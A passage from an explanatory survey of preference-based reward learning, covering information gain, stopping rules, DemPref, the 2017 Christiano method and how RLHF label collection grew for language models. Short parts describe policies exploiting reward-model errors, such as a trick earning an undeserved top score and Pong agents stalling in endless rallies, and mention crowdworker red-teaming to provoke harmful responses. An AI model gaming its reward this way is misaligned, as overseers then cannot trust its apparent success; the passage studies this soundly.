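| Identical pair | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (4, −4) | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| (0, 4) | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| (4, 0) | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Volume removal ranks the useless question first and scores (4, −4) and (0, 4) almost equally. Information gain scores (4, −4) clearly higher than (0, 4). In each case, one candidate gives both options equal reward, but the other three have larger reward gaps under (4, −4), so their answers to it would be more reliable. Information gain favors easier questions without a separate rule because less reliable answers carry less information.

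Information gain also takes about as much computation as the earlier score. With M sampled weight vectors, both scores are calculated from the probability of each answer under each sample, and information gain adds some logarithms.

In simulation, *Asking Easy Questions* compared the two scores on four tasks with 100 random reward functions, choosing each time from a list of 500,000 questions. It measured success by alignment, averaged over the individual samples of w, so a spread-out belief scores lower than a concentrated one. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially the early ones. That fits the tie described above, since volume removal under the logistic model has no basis for choosing between questions at the start. But the simulated people answered according to the same logistic model that the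 robot used, which favours information gain because it relies on predicting when a person will be unsure.

The tests with real people are therefore stronger evidence. Fifteen participants answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve about a physical Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with a seven-jointed arm. Each participant got 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without being told which method had produced each one. After every question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it had been to choose. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. They also reported less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, though this difference was significant only in the two simulations.

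At the end of the driving and tossing sessions, participants saw two trajectories, each optimised for the reward that one of the methods had learned. They significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this test on the Fetch arm because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long, so the evidence that easier questions produce a better reward comes from the simulations.

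Information gain comes with a weaker guarantee than the group first thought. *Asking Easy Questions* claimed that choosing greedily gives nearly as much information as the best sequence of questions, using the same argument from diminishing returns that the 2017 paper had used for volume. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) retracted this claim in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Information gain has diminishing returns on average, but the proof for a robot that adapts to the answers requires diminishing returns after every possible sequence of answers, and this condition doesn't hold. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of one candidate and gets an answer that points to another. Its belief may then be close to an even split, and a follow-up question that would have given almost no information before may now give nearly a full bit. Bıyık and colleagues add that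 the older guarantee for volume removal is also a poor guide to learning performance.

In 2021, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey found a side effect of easy questions. People infer what a robot knows from what it asks, so easy questions may lead them to believe it has learned less than it has.

In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) replaced volume removal with information gain in the batch method because of the failure cases found in 2019. They also chose batches with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favors sets of dissimilar items. They weighted each question by how informative it was, so that the batches were both varied and useful, and they report that this performed better than the simpler rules.

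### "About Equal", and when to stop

Another way to deal with a hard question is to let people say that it is hard. *Asking Easy Questions* adds a third answer, "About Equal", and a parameter δ for the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

P(B) is the same as P(A) with the two rewards swapped. At δ = 0, "About Equal" has zero probability and the model reduces to the logistic model. The experiments used δ = 1. If the two trajectories have equal rewards, the probability of "About Equal" is then 0.46, and A and B each have a probability of 0.27. If A's reward is higher by 4, the probability of "About Equal" drops to 0.04 and that of A rises to 0.95.

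The "About Equal" option also partly fixes volume removal. With three answers, the average volume removed can reach 2/3, but an identical pair removes only 0.64 because its three answers are no longer equally likely. In the simulations, the option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning under both scores, though information gain still did better. Part of the benefit came from the answer itself, which implies that w·ψ is close to zero. When the researchers had the robot discard these answers, it learned more slowly on three of the four tasks. The option helped even when the robot didn't know a person's δ in advance. All of this evidence comes from simulated people because the studies with real participants left the option out.

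The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking. *Asking Easy Questions* assigns each question a penalty in the same units as its information gain, such as a fixed amount for the person's time. The robot subtracts the penalty from the gain, picks the question with the largest difference, and stops when that difference is negative. In the four-candidate example, the best question initially gives 0.63 bits. After answer A to (4, −4), the most informative question in the table is (0, 4), which gives 0.40 bits. If every question has a penalty of 0.5 bits, the robot asks once and stops.

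The paper calls this rule optimal and gives a short proof. On average, asking other questions first cannot increase how much a given question adds. A series of questions is therefore worth at most the sum of what each would be worth if asked now, so if no single question is worth its cost now, no series is worth its total cost.

This works for a series fixed in advance, but a robot that picks each question based on earlier answers can do better. Suppose the unknown reward consists of two yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true. One question reveals the first fact, so it gains 1 bit, and it costs 1.1. Two follow-up questions concern the second fact. One works only if the first fact is true and the other only if it is false, and in the wrong case either answer is equally likely. Asked before the first fact is known, each follow-up gains 0.5 bits and costs 0.6. Each of the three questions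 costs 0.1 more than it gains, so under the rule the robot stops. But if it asked about the first fact and then used the follow-up that works, it would gain 2 bits for a cost of 1.7. The rule is a sensible heuristic for a greedy robot, but it is not always the best possible policy.

*Asking Easy Questions* tested the rule with a cost that favoured questions in which one feature differs much more than the rest, on the theory that people find these easier to interpret. In simulation, the robot stopped close to the point where total gains minus costs peaked. To set the size of the cost, the researchers first simulated 100 people and checked when alignment levelled off. Measuring alignment requires knowing the true weights, so a designer using the rule with real people has to value their time in some other way.

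### Starting from a demonstration

Even a well-chosen question yields at most one bit of information per answer. Palan and colleagues therefore went back to demonstrations, which are inaccurate but give the robot a lot of information at once. In their view, a robot that learns only from comparisons uses most of its questions to find the rough region of the true reward, then progresses quickly. Their method, DemPref, uses a demonstration to find that region and comparisons to search within it.

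The robot assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with a higher reward, and starts from the belief

b(w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ)

where Φ is the sum of the demonstrations' features and β expresses how much to trust them. Suppose someone demonstrates fast driving close to other cars, with features (3, −3), and β is 0.2. The four candidates (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) then move from 0.25 each to about 0.32, 0.10, 0.17 and 0.41. So the demonstration shifts the belief towards people who like speed and closeness without ruling anyone out. The formula is a simplification, because the probability of a demonstration should also depend on what else the car could have done. Driving at moderate speed is weak evidence for a love of speed if the car could have gone much faster.

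After this first step, the robot asks questions and updates its belief as before. The 2019 version chooses the questions by volume removal. The journal version by Bıyık and colleagues uses information gain and the stopping rule.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that demonstrations should come before questions. The robot has no influence over what a demonstration contains, so the demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it. But the robot can tailor its questions to what it already knows. After a demonstration, it can still ask any question it would have asked without one, and it may find a better one. The total information is therefore at least as high when the demonstration comes first.

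This argument strictly holds only for a single question, or for a robot that plans the whole series perfectly. A greedy robot might make a good first choice after the demonstration and still end up with a worse series. Bıyık and colleagues simulated one demonstration and 15 questions on four tasks, with 100 random rewards per task. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better than adding it afterwards, but the differences were small. Leaving out the demonstration worsened the results much more, especially in the first few questions.

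In simulations by Palan and colleagues, a robot with one demonstration and 10 answers did as well as a robot with no demonstration and 30 answers on the driving task, 35 on the lunar lander and 20 on the Fetch arm. These figures are rough, since they come from eight runs per condition, and the paper describes runs of 25 questions without explaining how it arrived at 30 and 35. The demonstrations came from a program that knew the true reward, and people will often give worse ones. On the Fetch arm, three demonstrations were worse than one, because they were of lower quality and made the robot confident in the wrong region.

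Palan and colleagues tried two further ways to learn more from each question. First, they asked people to rank several trajectories instead of picking a favourite. Ranking three trajectories taught the robot as much as picking the best of five. This is consistent with the number of possible answers, since three trajectories have six rankings (at most 2.6 bits) and a choice among five has five outcomes (at most 2.3 bits). Second, they kept the demonstration on screen as an extra option and replaced it whenever the person preferred a new trajectory, so every question included at least one reasonable trajectory. On the driving task with a poor demonstration, 10 questions of this second kind did as well as far more than 25 ordinary ones. With a good demonstration, about 10 did as well as about 20 ordinary ones.

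They left both out of their study on the physical Fetch arm, where 15 people trained the robot in two ways. One used five demonstrations, and the other, DemPref, used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated person would reach about the same accuracy either way. They then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the arm in simulation on each learned reward, and participants watched the results on the real robot in a layout different from the one used in training. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and more of them would choose DemPref for a similar task in future (p = 0.02 for both).

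This shows that replacing four awkward demonstrations with 15 comparisons was worthwhile on this arm. It doesn't show how much the remaining demonstration contributed, because nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone. The evidence for including a demonstration comes from the simulations.

Participants did not find DemPref easier to use, even though many had struggled to steer the arm. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, and one found the comparisons "tricky to understand". The study used neither batches nor information gain, so it had the same delays and confusing questions that the group was addressing in its other papers.

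### Regret, and a shared library

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally worth removing. But two weight vectors may lead the robot to behave in the same way, and then telling them apart doesn't help the person. Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a different objective based on regret, which is the reward a person loses when the robot does what would be best under the wrong weights. Their robot considers pairs of plausible weight vectors and finds the best behaviour for each vector. It then shows the person the two behaviours from the pair where mistaking one vector for the other would lose the most reward.

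Bıyık and Sadigh's group later collected such techniques in a modular software library called APReL. It works with any simulation that follows the interface of OpenAI Gym, a common toolkit of test environments. Researchers can add a new way of choosing questions without rewriting the rest of the library.

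## The OpenAI and DeepMind method of 2017: many quick comparisons and a neural reward

Christiano and colleagues also aimed to produce trajectories that a person prefers "while making as few queries as possible to the human", but they worked with Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and used no hand-coded features. A deep reinforcement learning agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience on such tasks, and nobody can watch and score all of it. So they had people judge a small sample of the behaviour, fitted a neural network to the judgements, and used it to score the rest. They used far more answers than the Stanford studies, 700 for a robot and 5,500 for a game, compared with between 15 and 150 from each person at Stanford.

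Christiano and colleagues report that a person has to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience. DeepMind's blog post on the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), gives a figure of around 0.1%. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips add up to 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a training run.

### Three processes at once

The method keeps a policy and a reward model, both neural networks, and runs three processes side by side:

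1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. Another program fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The three processes run in parallel, so the policy keeps training on the latest version of the reward model while the person is still looking at the clips.

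Each question compares two clips of whatever the policy happens to have done. Unlike Wilson's group and the Berkeley group, Christiano and colleagues didn't assume that they could reset the environment to a chosen state, so the two clips usually start in different states. One may show a robot in full stride and the other a robot lying on the floor. The written instructions told people to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happens in the clip.

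This also means that the method can't ask people about situations the policy never reaches. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem with a closely related method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agent made no progress from comparisons alone on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that need a lot of exploration. A robot that composes its own trajectories doesn't have this problem, but it needs a model of the dynamics to compose them.

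On the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons come from a policy that still acts at random. The rate of new comparisons then falls to half its initial value after 2 million frames and a third after 4 million. The reward model has to be reasonably good from the start, but it also needs some later labels because the policy reaches new situations as it improves. For Atari, the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carry enough weight.

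### Fitting the reward model

The person can answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The method discards the "can't tell" pairs. For the others, it records two numbers, μ(A) and μ(B), which are 1 and 0 if the person prefers A, 0 and 1 if they prefer B, and ½ each for a tie.

The reward model gives every time step a score, and the scores in a clip add up to R(A) or R(B). The logistic choice model turns the difference into a predicted probability P for each answer. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

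loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A preferred) + μ(B) ln P(B preferred)]

The loss for a clear answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. When the model predicted A with probability 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The loss for a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence, so at a reward gap of 4 in favour of A, the loss for answer B is about 4.0. The loss for a tie is smallest when the two clips have equal rewards, so training on a tie moves their rewards closer together. Training produces a single best-fitting reward function and assigns no probabilities to the alternatives.

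The assumed 10% of random answers changes the prediction to 0.9P + 0.05, since half of the random answers would favour each clip. No answer can then have a probability below 5%, and no single answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss. If someone presses the wrong key on a pair where the model's predicted rewards favour the right clip by 10, the loss under the plain formula is 10, and this one label pulls on the gap between the clips about as hard as a label can. With the adjustment, the pull is less than a thousandth of that, so the mistake barely affects the model. The adjustment may matter less than this arithmetic suggests, because an independent reproduction of the method, the code project *learning from human preferences*, left it out and still taught an agent to keep level with other cars in the racing game Enduro from human answers.

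For the robots, the reward model has two layers of 64 units, which makes 4,096 connections between the layers alone. The Atari model takes in four consecutive screen images and passes them through four convolutional layers, which detect small visual patterns. Both models have far more weights than there are labels, so they could memorise the labels. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues hold back 37% of the labels and penalise large weights. They adjust the penalty until the loss on the held-back labels is between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the labels used for training. If the ratio is much higher, the network is memorising, and if it is close to 1, the penalty is probably too strong.

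The researchers concede that the robot tasks didn't require a neural network, because the true rewards there are second-degree polynomials of the measured inputs, and a simpler learner could have exploited that. They chose a neural network so that the same method would work when the reward has no such simple form.

### Training a policy while the reward changes

Any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy on the reward model's scores. But the scores change as new labels arrive, so behaviour that earned a high reward may later earn a low one. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely and had already worked with changing rewards in other research.

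For the robots, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy. For Atari, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which a "critic" network estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation, and the policy shifts towards actions that turn out better than the estimate. They kept the standard settings except for TRPO's entropy bonus, an incentive to keep the actions varied. They adjusted it because the reward changes during training, and a policy that keeps repeating the same actions may never try the ones that now earn more.

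They also rescale the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread. This keeps the rewards used to train the policy at a steady size without changing the reward model's rankings.

### Choosing clips by disagreement

To choose which comparisons to ask for, the method trains three reward models instead of one. Each trains on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appear more than once and others not at all. The policy trains on the average of the three models' predicted rewards. The models should make similar predictions where the labels are enough to determine the reward, but may differ elsewhere.

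The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show. Each model predicts which clip the person will prefer, and the program keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) spells out this measure as a count of votes. If a fraction p of the models favours clip A, the variance is p(1 − p). With three models, this is either 0 (all agree) or 0.22 (one dissents), so the rule can only sort the candidates into two groups. A finer version would use the variance of the predicted probabilities. The table compares the two measures on invented predictions.

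| Pair | Predicted probability of A | Variance of votes | Variance of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Close call | 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.0001 |
| Agreement on A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Real dispute | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Both versions reject the identical pair, as information gain does. But the voting version can't distinguish a close call from a real dispute, and a person would find the close call hard to answer.

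Three networks are also a small sample of the possible rewards, compared with the 1,000 weight vectors that Bıyık and Sadigh used. If all three are wrong in the same way about a pair, they agree, and the program may not ask about it. As with Bıyık and Sadigh's greedy rule, the pairs the program keeps may also be nearly identical.

### Why the clips last one or two seconds

Akrour and colleagues had asked for rankings of whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, so each short comparison must have taken less than a tenth as long as a ranking. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer.

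This is a good exchange because each answer carries at most one bit, however long the clips are, so the 2,400 answers can carry up to a hundred times as much information as the 24. A preference between long trajectories is also harder to learn from, because it doesn't show which moment decided it. If a robot walks well for twenty seconds and then falls, the answer applies to the whole trajectory. A clip of a second and a half contains far fewer moments that could have decided the answer.

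Single frames were no better than short clips, although this reasoning suggests they should have been. Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while to understand what even a very short clip showed. For longer clips, the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to the length, and they tried to pick the shortest clip for which this was true. In the conference version of the paper, they add that going below 1 to 2 seconds saved little time per clip in early experiments. If a person needs 3 seconds to judge either one step or 25, it makes sense to show them 25.

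In their tests on the simulated robots, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, so the best length depends on how viewing time grows with clip length. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from people whose preferences conflict, supports the finding that longer clips help more per clip. With a fixed number of queries, the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered more than which clips it showed. Counting only queries ignores the extra viewing time, so this result isn't a reason to go back to whole trajectories.

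Short clips work best when good and bad events are visible as they happen, such as a ship exploding or a robot moving to the right. The reward model learns to score those events, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to get high scores. If the benefit of a risky move comes ten seconds later, a 1.7-second clip of the move doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips caused trouble in Q*bert because they can be confusing and hard to evaluate.

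### Results on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues ran most tests on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure success. They blacked out the score in the Atari games. They also kept episodes from ending when a robot fell over or a player died, because the agent could have learned from the ending that something had gone wrong. Some labels came from contractors and others from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

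On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 labels from the program, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues think the learned reward may be better shaped, meaning that it also rewards the behaviour that usually leads up to success. A conference reviewer was unconvinced, arguing that the program's labels should do strictly worse because they contain only part of the information in the true reward, and that the result deserved a more rigorous analysis. The labels do contain less information, but an agent can learn faster from a reward that provides less information about the final goal and more about the next step.

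Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on the four-legged robot Ant, where they were better. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this helped it learn. The human results are weaker evidence than the others because each comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the tasks. Contractors also had quite specific instructions. For the one-legged Hopper, for example, they had to judge clips first by how far it moved to the right, with its height as a tiebreaker. They were applying somebody else's criterion, whereas the Stanford studies tried to learn what each participant wanted.

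The seven Atari games were harder:

- On BeamRider and Pong, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with 3,300 labels from the program.
- On Seaquest and Q*bert, it eventually got near that level with the program's labels, but more slowly. With human labels, it never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved a good deal without catching up.
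- On Enduro, human labels beat A2C's usual training with the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely earns anything, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

The runs with human feedback used 5,500 labels per game. On most games, they did about as well as runs with the same number of program-generated labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as runs with 40% fewer. Leike and colleagues write more bluntly that on a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout", the system "failed to work at all".

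Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which no reward existed. Hopper learned to backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 queries in less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 queries. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300 queries, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave all of this feedback themselves, so these tests don't show that a novice could teach these behaviours.

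OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, compares the backflip with one trained on a hand-written reward. The team took two hours to write that reward, and the resulting flip was less elegant. The reward multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a sum that includes its height and how far it slides backwards. The Berkeley method could have learned such a reward only if a designer had already listed those products as features. The person gave under an hour of their time to the backflip, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

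OpenAI describes the 900 answers as about 900 bits of feedback, the most they could contain if every answer named a winner. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people supply only a few hundred bits an hour. Neither lab thought the number of labels was low enough. OpenAI promised to keep reducing it, and Leike and colleagues wrote that several hundred to several thousand pairs would be too many for real-world problems.

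### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by changing or removing one part at a time and training again. All of these ablations used labels from the program, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for most runs on each Atari game. They averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games.

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training, and the results were poor. The reward model was trained only on situations that an untrained policy reaches, so its predictions became unreliable as the policy improved and reached new ones. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Leike and colleagues report the same failure when feedback stops too early, and explain that the model can overestimate the reward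 in unfamiliar situations. Training then pushes the policy toward the situations where the model is most wrong. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep comparing clips while the policy trains.

Another ablation trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward instead of the outcomes of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though total rewards also show how much better one clip is than another. The size of the rewards varies a lot in those tasks, which makes exact values hard to predict, while a comparison only requires getting the order right. On Atari, where the program clipped rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

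The ablation most relevant to the Berkeley work kept the three reward models but picked clips at random, so comparing it with the full method isolates the effect of choosing questions. Another ablation used only one reward model, which also required picking clips at random. Comparing the two ablations isolates the effect of averaging three models.

Choosing by disagreement had no consistent advantage. Christiano and colleagues write that it "actually impairs performance" in some tasks, and they call the rule "a crude approximation". They plot learning curves for each task but don't say in the text which tasks the rule harmed or by how much. With three to five runs per curve, small differences between the two rules could easily be due to chance.

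Others working on the same kind of task came to a similar view. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement was no better than choosing at random for Atari and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped it. In the reproduction project's early experiments, training seemed more likely to succeed with random choice. The project's notes list two possible reasons. Asking about the most uncertain clips may produce too many questions about strange behaviour and too few about common situations, or the variance of a few networks may be a bad measure of uncertainty.

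In the conference version, candidate pairs also come from the agent's latest behaviour, so even a randomly chosen pair shows situations that the current policy reaches. In the driving simulations, a random question could concern any trajectory the car might take, including many that no sensible driver would consider. Selecting by disagreement therefore had less room to improve on random choice in Atari than volume removal had in the driving simulations.

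Christiano and colleagues would ideally have chosen queries by their expected value of information, which measures how much an answer would help the learner. Doing this exactly could require retraining the reward model and the policy for each possible answer to every candidate pair, which would take far longer than asking the person. They left the idea to future work.

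## How the labs' comparison data grew as RLHF moved to language models

Between 2018 and 2022 the labs' datasets grew from thousands of labels to more than a hundred thousand. Ibarz and colleagues planned for up to 6,800 labels per Atari game. Anthropic's first large assistant project collected about 162,000 labels. The labs still had to decide what people should compare, but mostly did so without estimating the reward model's uncertainty.

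A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a huge amount of existing text, a stage called pretraining, and can then use RLHF to improve its answers. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the finished response is the trajectory. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each response a single score. The compared responses therefore start from the same state, unlike most pairs of Atari clips, and generating another one takes only some computing.

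Three of the main papers come from OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summarising Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and a wide range of requests to produce InstructGPT. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) trained a chat assistant.

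| Work | Labels | Who labelled | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Up to 6,800 per game | Mostly a program, contractors in some runs | Random pairs of clips |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 for a style, 60,000 for summaries | Freelancers hired through Scale AI | Four responses from the original or current model |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | Workers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Two summaries from a changing mix of models and people |
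| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Four to nine responses, mostly from models trained on demonstrations |
| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 | Crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Two responses at each turn of a conversation |

The rows use different units. Each label in Ziegler's data picks the best of four samples, while each ranking in the InstructGPT data gives at least six pairwise comparisons.

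### Random pairs, convenient pairs and pairs that people went looking for

Ibarz and colleagues drew clips uniformly at random, first from the agent's initial trajectories and then from those it produced in each round of training. In some experiments, they also added labels without asking anyone. A program paired each of the agent's early clips with a random clip from a demonstration of the same game and recorded that the demonstration was better. With 500 initial questions of two clips each, this added 1,000 labels.

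For language, Ziegler and colleagues simply sampled four responses from the model and showed them to a labeller. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from many models. They admit that they "didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from" and chose what seemed best at the time. By their published counts, about 63% of the labels are for comparisons between summaries written by people or by models trained only to imitate people. The other 37% involve at least one model that they had already optimised against a reward model.

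Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from what customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and allowed at most 200 per user. These rules spread the questions out, a little like the Stanford rules for avoiding near-copies in a batch, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't score how informative each prompt would be.

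In the Anthropic project, the crowdworkers wrote the prompts. For the helpfulness data, they asked the model for help with any text-based task and picked the better response at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful responses, which is called red teaming, and picked the more harmful one. A worker who found a line of conversation that made the model respond harmfully could keep pursuing it. People were therefore searching for the model's weak spots, which is roughly what an acquisition function does for a robot.

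Conversations in the red-teaming data got steadily worse, though, because they always continued from the more harmful response. Finding a model's failures doesn't necessarily provide examples of what it should have done. Bai and colleagues think the decline made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to let workers pick the better response instead.

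They also left out every comparison where the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. This also selects comparisons, but only after the worker has spent time on them. Choosing questions by information gain is meant to avoid asking such questions.

### Ranking several responses at once

Reading a long prompt takes time, and comparing only two responses to it wastes some of that effort. This was Ziegler's reason for showing four. The logistic choice model extends easily: the predicted probability that the labeller picks response b is

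P(b) = exp r(b) / Σ exp r(i)

where r is the reward model's score and the sum runs over all four responses. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. A choice among four can carry up to 2 bits, twice as much as a choice between two.

Ouyang and colleagues went further and asked for a full ranking of 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which they said sped up collection. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. Over 33,207 prompts, that is roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

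The number of pairs overstates how much information the labeller provided, because some comparisons follow from others. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, which would carry up to 36 bits if they were independent. But nine responses can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so the ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits.

Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. With K = 9, it was training on each response eight separate times. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, so the network scores each response once and the nine scores are used for all 36 comparisons.

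Ranking aims to get more from each prompt, much as the Stanford work aimed to get more from each question. But it uses every pair among the K responses, easy or hard, and K random responses may differ in ways the reward model already captures.

### Showing people the reward model's favourites

Best-of-n sampling is closer to active learning. The model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. Stiennon and colleagues used it with n from 8 to 512, and by their published counts, about 18% of their comparisons include at least one summary picked this way. Bai and colleagues call it rejection sampling and most often used n = 16. They collected 52,000 helpfulness comparisons with it, more than the 44,000 they had collected from the initial model.

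Here the reward model selects the responses it scores highest, rather than those whose scores are most uncertain, but this can still uncover its mistakes. Suppose 5% of responses contain a trick that earns an undeserved top score. A labeller who sees one random response has a 5% chance of seeing the trick. If the labeller sees the highest-scoring of 16 responses, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, and the labeller can then mark it down. Training would otherwise push the policy towards such errors.

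If the reward model instead scores a good response too low, best-of-n discards it before anyone sees it, so the error stays hidden. A rule based on uncertainty might have caught the error if the uncertainty estimate was good enough.

### Labelling in rounds

Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting labels for text throughout training, as the 2017 method had done. They trained the reward model once at the start and retrained it 19 times during the run. Three quarters of the labels scheduled for after the start were due by the halfway point.

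Training on fresh comparisons improved summarisation but made no difference to story continuation. With 60,000 labels for each policy, labellers preferred the summaries from the policy trained on fresh comparisons to those from one trained only on the original model's responses in 64% of cases for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. The improvement is probably real, but the researchers warn that training runs vary a lot and that they couldn't afford to repeat them with human labels.

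Running everything at once was difficult because a bug in any part stopped the whole system. Scale AI also had to check its workers under time pressure, and by the time it noticed a careless one, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's labels. The summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers had not asked labellers to do this and did not notice it during the run.

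So Stiennon and colleagues slowed the next project down, alternating between sending labellers a large batch and retraining on everything collected so far. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used outputs from models trained only on demonstrations, and some used outputs from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

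Anthropic returned to a faster schedule and gave its workers a new model about once a week for five weeks, which produced another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues wanted more excellent responses in the dataset, and newer models wrote more of them. Their reward model was less accurate when both responses were good, partly because the dataset contained few excellent responses and partly because two good responses have similar scores. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant significantly higher. The researchers point out that the workers had probably also improved during the project, which complicates the comparison. They ran a further experiment with the size of the dataset held fixed.

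Collecting comparisons on the current policy's outputs shifts the questions towards the kinds of output where the reward model's next mistakes will do damage. The questions are chosen at random from those outputs, so people will still answer many whose answers the reward model could already have predicted.

### Why the labs stopped choosing by disagreement

The clearest documented reason is still that, in the 2018 Atari experiments, selecting clips with an ensemble was slower than choosing them at random and worked no better. Ibarz and colleagues still write that they would "ideally" select clips by uncertainty, so their objection was to that particular estimate of it.

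Ziegler and colleagues didn't reject active learning either. After their trouble with continuous collection they planned to move to batches, and they note that batches are a well-studied setting for active learning. The reward model learns from its labels by ordinary supervised learning, so any method for choosing a batch of examples in supervised learning would apply, with the current policy supplying the candidates. They cite three kinds of method:

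- Entropy methods use the unpredictability of the labels to choose a batch.
- Gradient methods look at how strongly an example would change the network's weights.
- Discriminative methods train a second model to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones, and ask about those that look least like anything labelled so far.

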